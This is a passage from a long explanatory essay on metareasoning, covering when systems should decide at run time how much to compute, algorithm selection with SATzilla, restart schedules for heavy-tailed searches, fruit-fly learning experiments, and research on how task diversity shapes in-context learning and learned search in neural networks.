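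The check is more valuable when gains vary more across tasks. Suppose extra computing always costs 4 and gains 4 on average, so that the two fixed rules still tie at zero. If every task gains exactly 4, a check is worthless. If 40% of tasks gain 10 and the rest gain nothing, a perfect check is worth 2.4. If 1% gain 400 and the rest gain nothing, it is worth 3.96. It can never be worth more than 4, the cost of the computing it might avoid. When a few tasks need far more effort than the rest, it tends to be better to decide at run time how much to compute, provided that a check that takes little computing can distinguish the long jobs worth finishing from the hopeless ones.

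Real checks make mistakes. At h = 40%, suppose the check costs 1 and misjudges a fraction e of both the tasks that benefit and those that don't. The average gain then falls from 1.4 to 1.4 − 4.8e, which is 0.92 at an error rate of 10% and zero at about 29%. Since h = 40% is the most favourable case, a check with a higher error rate than that wouldn't be worthwhile at any h.

### How many settings to have

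The check in this example chooses between two amounts of computing. A system could have many more settings, but choosing among them would take more effort. Milli, Lieder and Griffiths (2017), in *When Does Bounded-Optimal Metareasoning Favor Few Cognitive Systems?*, asked how many reasoning systems a mind should have if each performs a different amount of computation. They started from dual-process theory, the theory in psychology that people think in two ways, one fast and error-prone and the other slow and accurate.

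They modelled both a single decision between two alternatives and planning in a Markov decision process. In both settings, the best number of systems depended on how variable the environment was and how much computation metareasoning required. When two systems were best, one was fast but error-prone and the other slow but accurate.

In 2021 the same researchers extended the argument in *A Rational Reinterpretation of Dual Process Theories*. Having more systems makes the mind more flexible, but choosing between them takes more time and effort. The researchers found a plausible range of conditions in which the best design has one system that doesn't deliberate at all and another that deliberates to get more accurate answers. This supports mixed designs, at least in their models, but doesn't establish that human minds developed two systems for this reason.

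An invented example shows why a few settings can be enough. Suppose tasks need anything from one to eight units of computing, with each amount equally common, and an answer is useless until the task has had enough. A system with one setting must give every task eight units. With settings of four and eight, the average falls to six. Four evenly spaced settings lower it to five, and eight settings lower it to 4.5. Suppose also that choosing between two settings takes one check, choosing among four takes two, and choosing among eight takes three. The table gives the average computing used per task, including the checks.

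| Settings | Check costs 0.3 | Check costs 0.8 | Check costs 1.5 | Check costs 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 6.8 | 7.5 | 8.5 |
| 4 | 5.6 | 6.6 | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| 8 | 5.4 | 6.9 | 9.0 | 12.0 |

As each check uses more compute, the best number of settings falls from eight to four, then two, then one, because each doubling adds a check but saves only half as much as the one before. The best number also depends on how much the tasks vary. If every task needed either seven or eight units, a second setting would save only half a unit on average, so a check that used 0.8 units would no longer be worthwhile.

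### Why ideal metareasoning is impractical

These examples assume that somebody already knows the best choice of how much to compute. Conitzer and Sandholm proved that finding that choice can be very hard, even in simplified problems.

One of their problems is about dividing time between tasks. A newspaper company receives its orders at midnight and needs delivery routes for three cities by 5 a.m. It knows exactly how much money its planning program will save in each city for any given running time. With five hours, the most it can save is 2.5, for instance by spending three hours on one city and two on another. With six hours, it should instead spend all its time on the third city, for a saving of 4.

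Conitzer and Sandholm proved that deciding whether a target saving is achievable is NP-complete. Nobody knows an algorithm that solves every case of such a problem in reasonable time, and most theorists think none exists. Conitzer and Sandholm note that their proof establishes only a weak form of hardness, which may allow practical algorithms when the numbers involved are small. They also note that the problem becomes easy if every extra hour on a city saves less than the one before. Many real programs don't follow that pattern because they have a setup phase in which nothing improves.

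The digging robot, by contrast, has to decide which option to investigate without knowing what it will find. Conitzer and Sandholm proved that this problem is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any NP-complete problem. The result holds even if investigating an option takes a single step and every possible outcome is worth −1, 0 or 1.

The hardest of their problems is working out what situation the system is in. A robot comes to a gap in the floor, which is equally likely to be a staircase, a hole or a canyon. Descending a staircase is worth 2, jumping a hole 1 and walking away 0. A wrong guess destroys the robot, so it has to be certain before it descends or jumps. If it has time for only one test, it should check whether it is indoors, because in this example a "yes" proves that the gap is a staircase. With time for two, it should first drop an object and listen for the landing. The sound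 shows which test to run next, although it can't identify the gap. This plan is worth 5/12 on average, compared with 1/3 for any plan that starts with another test.

A rule that looks only one computation ahead would give the dropped object no value and lose a fifth of what was achievable. Conitzer and Sandholm proved that the general problem is PSPACE-hard, which theorists believe makes it harder than NP-complete problems. They say their results are not an argument against metareasoning. The proofs concern methods that find the best choice in every case, and a quick method could still do well in most.

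Lin and colleagues (2015), in *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty*, studied a system that can pause to improve its plan before each action. They combined the state of the world and the state of the planner's calculations into one larger planning problem, in which the system repeatedly chooses between following its current plan and spending more time planning. Solving this larger problem gives the ideal times to pause.

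Lin and colleagues proved that this takes at most polynomially longer than solving the original problem. But their proof involves running the planner to the end to see how its calculations will develop, and by then the system already has the solution and no longer needs to decide whether to keep looking. They add that ideal metareasoning is "appreciably more expensive" than solving the original problem. Their theorem gives only an upper limit on the extra time, so it doesn't prove that every method must take longer.

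If metareasoning takes noticeable computation, a system also needs to decide how much of it to do. Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, describe the resulting regress. Suppose a system wants the plan with the highest utility U but lacks the resources to search for it. It might instead maximise U − C, where C is a penalty for the computation needed to evaluate the plan. But searching for the maximum of U − C also takes computation, which C leaves out. Adding a penalty for that search creates a third problem, and so on without end. Ortega and colleagues say that each new problem is typically harder than the last. They conclude that no system can take full account of its own deliberation, though they accept that systems can still use metareasoning.

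Their alternative is to let something outside the system limit its deliberation. The system considers options in a random order, weighted by what it already knows, and takes the first one that passes a partly random quality test, which can be lenient or strict. In a simulation with a million options, stricter tests led to better choices and longer searches, with diminishing returns. The length of the search depends on how common good options are, so adding options doesn't lengthen it if the proportion of good ones stays the same. The system never reasons about how much computation it uses, but someone still has to choose how strict the test is.

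### Approximate and learned stopping rules

Bounded optimality avoids the regress because a designer chooses the stopping rule before the program runs. The designer can compare several programs over many tasks, count all the computing each one uses, and keep the one that does best on average. That program may use a crude stopping rule that is wrong on some tasks.

Lin and colleagues built such an approximation. Their planner keeps an upper estimate of the cost of each action, which falls as planning continues. The method assumes that the next round of planning will lower each estimate by no more than the last round did. It then calculates how likely the action with the lowest estimate is to change and how much the system would gain. The system pauses to plan if the expected gain exceeds the cost of the delay. The calculation looks only one round ahead, but is repeated at every step.

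The researchers tested this on a simulated grid, 100 squares on each side, where winds push the system off course. They compared the metareasoner with simpler rules, such as planning for a set number of rounds at the start or planning with a set probability at each step. In the simplest version, the system stayed where it was while it planned. Its initial plan cost about ten times as much as the best possible one, so more planning could improve it a lot. The metareasoner beat every simple rule at every combination of costs tested, even though the researchers tried many settings for those rules.

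In another version, the wind carried the system away from its goal while it planned. Planning for one to three rounds at the start and then acting was close to the best possible strategy. The metareasoner did well in many runs but got stuck in others. When it reached an unfamiliar square, it had no record of how its estimates had been changing, so it stopped to plan, and the wind blew it to another unfamiliar square. It did much better with added winds along the top edge that carried the system back towards its goal, which suggests that the harm came mainly from mistakes the system couldn't undo.

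A fixed amount of planning can therefore be better than a run-time decision, but the builder has to know the right amount. In these tests the right amount differed from one version to another, while the metareasoner needed no tuning. However, the comparison counted moves and planning but did not count the metareasoning separately, as if the check in the check-cost example added nothing to the total. The metareasoning was designed to be quick and may have added little, but the tests don't show how much it could add before the advantage disappeared. Lin and colleagues also tried looking more than one round ahead, which can matter when a computation is useful only in combination with another. This made performance worse because prediction errors accumulated.

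Some working software already uses approximate metareasoning. Hüllermeier, Mohr and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Machine Learning, Bounded Rationality, and Rational Metareasoning*, discuss programs that choose a learning method and its settings for a new dataset. Evaluating a candidate means training and testing a model, which takes a lot of computation. One such program, auto-sklearn, begins with candidates that did well on earlier datasets. Another, ML-Plan, uses the data and its results so far to decide when to stop looking for new candidates and re-examine the best ones. Hüllermeier and colleagues doubt that existing programs of this kind are provably optimal.

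A system can also learn its rule from experience, as language models do when developers train them to ration their thinking. Russell and Subramanian analysed a machine that learns both its decision procedures and how good each one is. They proved that, with high probability, the resulting program falls short of the best one by no more than the error in the learned procedures plus twice the error in the quality estimates. More training examples reduce both errors.

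A learned rule requires most of its computing before the system is in use, so the break-even calculation for stored procedures also applies to it. In the check example, a check that uses 1 unit of computing gives an average net gain of 1.4 units per task when 40% of tasks benefit. If learning the check took 14,000 units, the gains would equal that after 10,000 tasks.

The rule can become obsolete before then if the distribution of tasks changes. Russell and Subramanian's guarantee assumes that the distribution stays the same, an assumption they call too restrictive. They suggest that a learning system without room for one lasting best program would have to plan over a shorter period and rewrite itself as its current program went out of date.

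The damage from drift depends on what changes. Suppose the share of tasks that benefit from extra computing alternates between 60% and 20%, with equal numbers of tasks at each level. Always computing and never computing both average zero. Even a manager who switched between them at exactly the right moments would average only 1 per task. Checking each task still averages 1.4, because checking a task doesn't require knowing the share. But if the signs of a promising task change, the check can become no better than a coin toss. Checking then loses an average of 1 per task, which is worse than never computing.

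## Experiments on algorithms and animals: variety, heavy tails and change

The costs and error rates in those examples were invented, but researchers have measured real ones for programs that solve logic problems. Those experiments provide evidence about variety and heavy tails in effort. Some of the most direct evidence about drift comes from fruit flies that biologists bred for dozens of generations in changing conditions.

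### Choosing a solver for each formula

DPLL and its many descendants work on satisfiability (SAT), the problem of deciding whether a formula's variables can be set to true or false so that the formula is true. Engineers translate planning, scheduling and circuit-checking problems into such formulas. *SATzilla* (Xu, Hutter and colleagues, 2008) tested seven solvers with a limit of 20 minutes per formula, and counted only formulas that at least one solver could finish. Kcnfs06 finished 81% of the randomly generated formulas but only 13% of those from industry. Eureka finished 40% of the random formulas and 84% of the industrial ones.

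The usual way to choose a solver is to run every candidate on a sample of problems and keep the one with the best average. In 1976 John Rice described an alternative, the algorithm selection problem. According to the survey *Algorithm Selection for Search*, his model has a set of possible problems, some measurable features of each problem, a set of algorithms and a measure of performance. The aim is to find a rule that uses a problem's features to select the algorithm that will perform best on it. Measuring the features takes time, so they need to be quick to compute as well as informative.

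SATzilla is a rule of this kind. Before it goes into use, its builders run the candidate solvers on thousands of formulas from past competitions and fit a statistical model for each solver. The model predicts the solver's performance from 48 features of a formula, such as the number of variables and how far a one-second trial search gets. Given a new formula, SATzilla first runs one or two solvers for a few seconds in case the formula is easy. If they don't solve it, SATzilla measures the features and runs the solver with the best predicted performance. If measuring the features takes too long, it uses a default solver.

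The table compares SATzilla with the best single solver on each set of formulas. It counts a run that hit the limit as 20 minutes. SATzilla trained only on the row's own category in the first three rows, and on all three categories in the last row.

| Formulas | Best single solver, average time | SATzilla, average time | Best single solver, solved | SATzilla, solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 351 s | 84 s | 78.4% | 97.8% |
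| Handmade | 408 s | 131 s | 72.4% | 95.6% |
| Industrial | 282 s | 233 s | 85.9% | 93.1% |
| All three | 509 s | 172 s | 62.9% | 92.9% |

Xu and colleagues used 19 solvers in these tests and again left out every formula that no solver could finish, so a perfect selector would solve 100% of the rest. On random formulas, the best single solver falls 21.6 percentage points short and SATzilla falls 2.2 points short, so SATzilla closes about 90% of the gap. It closes 84% of the gap on handmade formulas, 51% on industrial ones and 81% on the mixed set.

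If variety is what makes selection worthwhile, the mixed set should gain the most. It does in seconds saved (337 per formula) and in extra formulas solved (30 points). But SATzilla was 4.2 times as fast as the best single solver on random formulas, and only 3 times as fast on the mixed set. Random formulas also vary in a way that affects which solver to use, since some have solutions and some don't. Local search, which starts from a complete guess and keeps altering it, can find solutions very quickly but can never prove that none exists. The industrial set gained least. One solver already solved 86% of it, and in an earlier round of tests, measuring the features took 14 seconds on average, against 3 for random formulas.

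Lindauer, Hoos and colleagues (2015) say that selectors have improved the state of the art on heterogeneous sets of problems. SATzilla's results suggest that a selector helps only if the best solver differs from problem to problem, and a label such as "random" or "industrial" captures only part of that variation. If a builder used the label alone and gave each category its best single solver, the average time would be about 350 seconds, weighted by the number of formulas collected in each category. Sorting by label would therefore achieve nearly half of SATzilla's saving on the mixed set. The rest depends on examining individual formulas or on the quick attempts at the start.

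SATzilla's quick first attempts follow a fixed rule. On the mixed set, it ran two solvers for two seconds each before measuring anything, and they solved 47% of the formulas.

Training on a broader range of formulas also made the selector worse. The version that Xu and colleagues trained on all three categories averaged 113 seconds on random formulas, compared with 84 for the specialised version. The difference was larger on handmade formulas, at 215 seconds against 131, which Xu and colleagues attributed to the general version's difficulty in identifying which of these formulas had solutions. On industrial formulas, the two versions performed almost equally well.

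Building the selector took far more computing than writing the small programs described earlier, which broke even after about 17 uses. Xu and colleagues had 3,976 formulas for training and tuning. Running all 19 solvers for the full 20 minutes on every formula would have taken 91 million seconds, or nearly three years on one processor. The selector saved 337 seconds per solvable formula, so it would need about 270,000 of them to save that much time. The true figures are lower because many runs finished early.

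A computer with several processors can run several solvers at once instead of choosing one, which requires no features and no training. Kashgarani and Kotthoff (2021), in *Is Algorithm Selection Worth It?*, compared this approach with algorithm selection using solvers from a 2018 competition, and found that selection was better when there were many solvers.

SATzilla decides very little at run time. Like a system that routes questions between language models, it only picks a method, and it does so by a rule its builders fixed in advance. It doesn't learn from the formulas it meets or change course halfway through one. Its mistakes are also mild, because a badly chosen solver wastes up to 20 minutes and then reports that it has no answer. An AI tool that picks the wrong method for an insurance claim may produce a plausible wrong decision. SATzilla is good evidence that choosing a method for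 each task helps when tasks vary, but an agent that composes its own steps has more options to choose from and can make more serious errors.

### Restarting a search that takes too long

The same solver can also take very different times on the same problem. In *Heavy-Tailed Phenomena in Satisfiability and Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, Gomes, Selman and colleagues (2000) studied solvers that build a solution one choice at a time and backtrack when they reach a contradiction. Such solvers normally use a fixed rule to pick between equally promising choices. The researchers made them pick at random instead, and sometimes included choices that were almost as promising. They then ran the same solver on the same problem 10,000 times.

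One problem was to complete a partly filled 11-by-11 Latin square, a grid in which each symbol appears once in every row and column. Half the runs finished after at most one backtrack, but 0.5% had not finished after 100,000 backtracks. On a school timetabling problem, 80% of runs finished within 1,000 backtracks and 5% had not finished after a million.

Gomes and colleagues describe such running times with a formula for the chance that a run takes longer than x:

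P(X > x) ≈ C × x^(−α), with α between 0 and 2

This chance falls slowly as x grows, whereas in a normal distribution it falls very quickly. If α is ½, a run 100 times as long is only 10 times as rare. If α is 1 or less, the formula gives an infinite average. In the Latin square experiment, the average kept fluctuating as more runs were added, because an occasional enormous run raised it, while the median quickly settled at one backtrack.

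The remedy is to give up early and start again with fresh random choices. In the timetabling example, 5% of runs take more than a million backtracks, so the average must be at least 50,000. A program that restarts after every 1,000 backtracks succeeds on 80% of its attempts, so it averages 1.25 attempts, or at most 1,250 backtracks. Its chance of failing ten times in a row is about one in ten million. Gomes and colleagues report that restarts made the search up to 100 times as fast in their tests on hard planning, scheduling and circuit problems.

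Choosing 1,000 as the limit requires some knowledge of how long runs usually take. In 1993 Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman published a schedule that works without it. The limits on successive attempts are

1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 8, …

where one unit might be 100 backtracks. The first two attempts get one unit each and the third gets two. The schedule then repeats those three attempts and adds one of four units, repeats all seven and adds one of eight, and continues in the same way. The first 15 attempts include eight of one unit, four of two units, two of four and one of eight, so each length gets eight units of time in total. Whatever the right limit is, the schedule soon reaches a length close to it and gives that length a fair share of the time.

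The universal schedule is slower than restarting at the right limit. *Faster Motion Planning via Restarts* (2025), which applies restarts to programs that plan movements, reports that if the best restart strategy for a known distribution takes an average time T, the universal schedule takes on the order of T × log T. In the worst case, no strategy that lacks knowledge of the distribution can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

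For example, suppose each attempt has a 50% chance of finishing after four units of time and otherwise never finishes. Without restarts, the average time is infinite. Someone who knew the distribution would restart every four units and finish in eight on average. The universal schedule takes about 22 on average, nearly three times as long, but it would also work if the right limit were 40 or 4,000 units.

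These restarts show that a heavy tail in effort does not always require a system that deliberates about its computing. The schedule uses very different amounts of computation on different tasks, yet its designers fixed every limit in advance, and at run time it checks only whether an answer has appeared. Russell and Subramanian's program with doubling deadlines works on a similar principle.

Deliberation might still improve on the schedule. The guarantee is relative to strategies based on how long runs tend to take, without information about how the current run is going. A program that detected early signs of a hopeless run could do better than any such strategy, if the signs were reliable and quick to check. A builder can also tune the schedule to the tasks. *Restart Schedules for Ensembles of Problem Instances* (Streeter, Golovin and Smith, 2007) presents methods for choosing one schedule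 for a set of problems, either from training data or by adjusting it as new problems arrive.

Whether restarting helps depends on where the heavy tail comes from. Gomes and colleagues noticed that some apparently very hard problems became easy on some runs once the solver made random choices. The difficulty came from the combination of the problem and the solver's path, so another path could avoid it. But if a theorem needs a week of searching on every path, restarting each hour will never prove it. The universal schedule eventually reaches week-long attempts, after a good deal of time on short ones. The check in the previous section's worked example is meant for this second kind of tail, in which the tasks themselves differ in how much they gain from more computing.

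For AI tools, restarting is most useful when the system can recognise success with little effort and a failed attempt does no lasting damage. A coding agent with good automated tests meets both conditions, since it can detect a bad patch and discard it. An agent that has emailed the wrong customers can't undo that by restarting. Even where restarts work, they determine only how much to compute, not which steps to take within each attempt.

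### Fruit flies in a changing environment

In animals, an inborn preference corresponds to a fixed procedure, while learning adjusts behaviour during life. According to the biologist Mery, the most widely accepted view is that learning evolves because it lets an animal adapt when the consequences of an action vary between generations or within a lifetime. On this view, more change should lead to more learning.

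In *Components of change in the evolution of learning and unlearned preference*, Dunlap and Stephens (2009) split "change" into fixity and the reliability of experience. Fixity is how consistently the same action is best from one generation to the next. The reliability of experience is how well a fly's experience predicts its best action.

A simple model with invented numbers shows why the two need separating. Suppose a fly can lay its eggs in one of two places, and place A is better in a fraction f of generations, where f is at least one half. Early experience points a fly to the better place with probability r. A fly with an inborn preference for A chooses well with probability f, and a fly that follows its experience chooses well with probability r. If learning has a biological cost equivalent to losing a share c of good choices, evolution should favour learning when

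r − c > f

The table shows how each kind of fly does when c is 10 percentage points.

| How often place A is better | Experience is right 55% of the time | Experience is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 95% of generations | Preference 95%, learning 45% | Preference 95%, learning 80% |
| 50% of generations | Preference 50%, learning 45% | Preference 50%, learning 80% |

The environment is nearly constant in the top row and random in the bottom row. At the bottom of the left-hand column, the inborn preference is almost useless, but learning is even worse, because the fly's experience gives it almost no information and learning has drawbacks of its own. Change alone therefore doesn't favor learning. Learning does better only in the bottom right-hand cell, where the best place varies and experience is a good guide to it.

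Very fast change can even make learning less useful. If conditions shift within a fly's lifetime, what the fly learned early may be wrong by the time it acts, so r falls along with f.

Dunlap and Stephens tested both variables by breeding flies for 30 generations under different combinations of them. Learning evolved under some combinations and non-learning under others, depending on how the two variables interacted. Other breeding experiments support the biological trade-off in the model, since flies that evolved to tolerate poor food as larvae became worse at learning.

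Dunlap and Stephens (2014), in *Experimental evolution of prepared learning*, then asked why animals learn some things more easily than others. They paired an unpleasant taste with a colour or an odour, and varied how reliable each kind of cue was. After 40 generations, the flies learned well from the kinds of cue that had been reliable for their ancestors. *Origins of Knowledge*, a review of what young animals know without training, cites this as support for the idea that the reliability of past associations shapes a species' learning abilities. The flies ended up with a mixed design, in which evolution determined which kind of cue they relied on and each fly learned what the cue currently meant.

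The distinction between change and reliable cues also applies to software. In the earlier example, head office lowered the signing limit for invoices. An agent that reads the current policy document will apply the new limit, but one that infers the rule from past approvals will get it wrong, as the old program does, because those approvals followed the old limit. So drift favours run-time decisions only if the system can consult a source that shows what has changed, and the cost of consulting it reduces the saving.

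Learning is also different from deliberating. A fly that avoids an odour after a bad taste has replaced one stored response with another, and the experiments did not require it to weigh up which computations to perform. A company gets a similar benefit if a programmer updates the invoice program whenever the limit changes, although the program remains a fixed procedure. With the earlier round numbers, rewriting the program after each change is cheaper than working out the rule for every invoice if more than 20 invoices arrive between changes and somebody notices each change straight away.

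## Training experiments: does task variety produce general procedures inside a model?

The fruit flies evolved some of their responses and learned the rest. Neural networks can end up with a similar mixture. Training adjusts a network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until the network performs well. The trained network may store many ready-made responses, or it may contain a general method for working out a response to each new task. If varied tasks favour general methods, developers could produce run-time problem solving without programming or even intending it.

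*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) argues that task variety does produce general procedures inside a model. It defines an optimiser as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it, and calls a trained network of this kind a mesa-optimiser. The definition depends on how a system works internally, so a network's good results don't prove that it searches. A bottle cap, for example, keeps water in a bottle very well without searching for ways to do so.

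### Dividing the effort between training and run time

Simple rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so training has no need to produce a network that searches. In chess, most positions in a long game are new. Training then has to find responses that work across every position that might arise, whereas a search at run time has to deal only with the position on the board. Hubinger and colleagues turn this into a formula, in which the best amount of run-time search is the x that maximises

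(P − f(x)) ÷ N + x

Here N is the number of situations or tasks, called instances, that each need a completely different policy. P is the total optimisation that training performs, roughly proportional to the number of training steps. The trained network itself performs x bits of optimisation on each instance, and f(x) is the part of P needed to produce a network that can do this. P and f(x) are also in bits, and each bit halves the set of remaining candidates. Training uses the remaining P − f(x) to tune the network's responses and must divide it among the N instances, while the network applies all x bits to whichever instance it faces.

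The numbers in this example are our own. Suppose P is 10,000 and f(x) is x², so each extra unit of search takes more training to learn than the one before. The best x is then N/2, until the training budget runs out.

| Instances (N) | Best amount of search (x) | Tuning per instance | Total per instance | Total without search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 4,999.5 | 5,000.5 | 5,000 |
| 20 | 10 | 495 | 505 | 500 |
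| 200 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 50 |

Search adds 0.01% to the total with two instances and doubles it with 200. At 200, learning to search uses the whole training budget, so more variety can't raise x further.

Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions. In it, every instance has its own policy, as each of the 10,000 task types had its own program in the simple break-even model. They also admit that N is vague, because an environment can vary in detail while its broad features stay the same.

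### When run-time search has a price

Hubinger and colleagues note that a network can do only so much computing, but their formula includes no penalty for the computing that search uses at run time, up to that limit. Suppose each unit of search carries a penalty c, measured in the same units as its benefit. The quantity to maximise becomes (P − f(x)) ÷ N + (1 − c)x. With the same P and f(x), the best x is (1 − c)N/2, and the training budget still limits it to 100.

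| Price of a unit of search | N = 2 | N = 20 | N = 200 | N = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 | 50 | 100 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At a price of 1, the run-time computing that search uses cancels out its benefit, so search isn't worthwhile however varied the tasks are. At any lower price, some search is always worthwhile if f(x) is x², because the first small amount takes almost no training. If f(x) is 20x + x², even a little search is hard to learn, and the variety needed to justify it rises with the price of run-time computing. N must be above 20 at a price of zero, above 40 at a price of 0.5 and above 200 at a price of 0.9.

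The formula also assumes a fixed training budget. If a builder can train the model more, there is a break-even number of uses, as with stored programs, because tuning takes compute once, while search takes it at every use.

Hubinger and colleagues expect a penalty on running time to favour precomputation, in which training builds useful rules of thumb into the network in advance. A penalty on the length of the network's description should instead favour search. A list of every turn in a large maze is long, while a program that can solve any maze is short, so pressure for a short description might produce search even if training used only one maze. Task variety is therefore not the only possible cause of search, and it may not be enough to produce search when running time is penalised.

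In "Risks from Learned Optimization", Hubinger and colleagues offered theory instead of examples because they expected mesa-optimisation to appear mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019. They suggested restricting the training tasks as one way to make it less likely.

### How many tasks it takes to generalise

Later experiments have tested the weaker claim that varied training produces general methods, whether or not those methods involve search. Many of these experiments study in-context learning, a trained network's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its parameters.

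Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, found that this ability can depend on whether the number of training tasks passes a threshold. They trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on a simple prediction problem. Each task was a hidden list of eight numbers. Each example had eight inputs and one output, calculated by multiplying each input by its hidden number, summing the results and adding some random noise. The network saw up to 16 examples of a task and had to predict the outputs.

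In this setting the researchers could control variety exactly by choosing how many hidden lists to use in training. They could also compare the network with two ideal predictors. One, called dMMSE, stores the training tasks and averages them, giving more weight to those that better fit the examples in the prompt. The other is ridge regression, a standard statistical method that estimates the hidden numbers from the examples and shrinks the estimates slightly towards zero. It is the best possible predictor for new tasks of this kind.

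For example, suppose each task has one hidden number, training included only the values 1 and 3, and the hidden number in a new task is 5. The prompt shows that an input of 1 gives 5 and an input of 2 gives 10. The memorising predictor estimates 3, the closest value it has stored. Ridge regression estimates about 4.8 at the noise level used in most of the experiments.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the network did as well as the memorising predictor on tasks from training and poorly on new ones. As the number of tasks rose, its answers moved towards those of ridge regression. To find the threshold, Raventós and colleagues trained the network on more examples without adding tasks. Below the threshold, the extra examples made the network behave more like the memorising predictor, while above it they made the network more like ridge regression and so better at new tasks.

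The threshold was between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks for Raventós and colleagues' standard eight-layer network, and between 2,048 and 4,096 for a smaller four-layer one. Even above the threshold, memorising would have given a lower error on the training tasks, so the general method can't have appeared just because it fitted the training data best. They suspect that something in the training process favours it, but did not identify the cause.

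The number of tasks the network needed grew much more slowly than the number of possible tasks, which rises exponentially with the length of the hidden list. When the list grew from 8 numbers to 16 and then 32, the threshold only about doubled each time, to roughly 32,768 and then 65,536. Chapman made a similar point about stacks of blocks. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) also studies shared structure, and measures variety by the low-dimensional subspaces that tasks occupy instead of by counting tasks. In its theoretical analysis, a network first learns what the tasks have in common and then learns their differences much faster.

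Nobody can apply these thresholds directly to office work, because, as Raventós and colleagues point out, it is unclear how to divide ordinary text into tasks. The threshold also depends on the network and its training. Making a small network deeper or wider raised the threshold, apparently because the larger network could memorise more. Weight decay, a training technique that keeps parameters small, lowered it but made predictions worse. A business with 20,000 kinds of task therefore couldn't conclude from that number that its model will generalise.

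### Longer training can bring memorising back

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, tested whether the same two kinds of predictor describe networks trained on other problems. In one setting, the network was given a series of balls drawn from an urn and had to estimate the mix of colours. The second was the regression problem just described, and in the third the network had to label a noisy item by finding its match among labelled examples. In all three, the networks' behaviour moved between a memorising predictor, which assumes that every task comes from the training set, and a generalising one, which allows for any task of the same kind.

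They explain these shifts as a trade-off between error and complexity. In simplified notation,

log odds of memorising = γ × t^(1 − α) × (advantage in error) − (penalty for complexity)

Here t is the amount of training. The advantage in error is how much better the memorising predictor does on the training tasks, and the penalty reflects how much more complex it is. The researchers estimated complexity by compressing the code and data for each predictor and measuring the file sizes. The memorising predictor's file includes every training task, so it grows as tasks are added. The constants γ and α, and a third constant inside the penalty, come from fitting the formula to the networks' behaviour.

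The formula resembles the break-even rule for stored procedures. Memorising carries a one-off complexity penalty and gives a small benefit on each training example, so it takes over only after enough training. Because the total benefit grows more slowly than the amount of training, a larger penalty delays the switch to memorising disproportionately. If α were ½, for example, doubling the penalty would quadruple the training needed. Adding tasks delays the switch further by shrinking memorising's advantage in error.

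The formula, with three fitted constants, predicted the networks' answers closely, and on the regression problem it accounted for 97% of the variation on average. These tests used sequences from the training tasks, and Wurgaft and colleagues left predictions for new tasks to later work.

At intermediate levels of variety, the networks first learned the general method and later went back to memorising. Networks with wider layers memorised more. Training a larger model for longer on the same tasks may therefore produce one that handles unfamiliar tasks worse. Hubinger and colleagues' formula allows a milder version of this effect. With 20 instances in the worked example, raising P from 10,000 to 100,000 leaves search at 10 but raises tuning from 495 to 4,995 per instance, so prepared responses make up more of the total.

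Wurgaft and colleagues disagree with Raventós and colleagues about the effect of further training when task variety is high. Raventós and colleagues reported that, above the threshold, further training only moves a network towards the general method. They saw no reversal even after training small networks for two million steps, or about a billion sequences. Wurgaft and colleagues found that networks trained on the urn problem slowly drifted towards memorising, even with many tasks. They accept that this reversal might never happen if there are so many tasks that the memorising and general predictors give almost the same answers.

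Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) offer a possible reconciliation in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, where they found evidence of two thresholds. Their tasks were Markov chains, random processes in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current one. Below the first threshold, the networks memorised the chains in the training set. Between the two, they learned a general method but later switched to memorising. Above the second, Gibson and colleagues expect the general method to last however long training continues.

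They attribute the first threshold to a race between two circuits inside the network, and the second to limits on how many chains it can store. Near the second threshold, halving the remaining distance to it made the period of generalising roughly four times as long. An experiment of ordinary length might therefore not distinguish a very slow return to memorising from no return. The claim about what happens above the second threshold is still a hypothesis.

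Two other papers support the broad pattern. In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), a network trained on 10 tasks got worse at new ones as training continued, while one trained on 100 improved steadily. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) suggests that the trade-off between new and training tasks depends on the type of learner. As task variety increased, a learner with fixed features got better at new tasks but less accurate on the training tasks, while one that develops its own features mainly got better at new tasks.

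### What the general method computes

Gibson and colleagues also traced how the general method works. The network's first layer adds information to each state about the state before it. The second layer then finds earlier occurrences of the current state and combines the states that followed them. In the sequence A B C A C A, for instance, A was followed once by B and once by C, so the network gives B and C the highest probabilities of coming next. The method works on chains that never appeared in training.

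The procedure is general, but it isn't a search in Hubinger and colleagues' sense, because it doesn't compare candidate plans against an objective. The amount of computation is also fixed, since the network uses the same two layers whether the next state is almost certain or nearly random.

The memorising circuit also uses those two layers. It identifies which known chain produced the sequence and retrieves that chain's probabilities. For a given network and prompt, the two methods therefore take about the same amount of computing, so the experiments can't show which would be cheaper to run. The methods may still differ in the prompt length they need, since Gibson and colleagues note that recognising a known chain takes a shorter sequence than estimating the behaviour of a new one. Longer prompts cost more with language models, so a general method might cost more per task, but these experiments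 did not measure that cost.

### A strong chess player without explicit search

Hubinger and colleagues used chess as an example of a game in which training alone isn't enough. The best chess programs of the time combined a trained network with hand-written search. They thought that if someone managed to train an ordinary network to play well by trial and error, it would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search, considering possible moves, then the replies to each, and so on.

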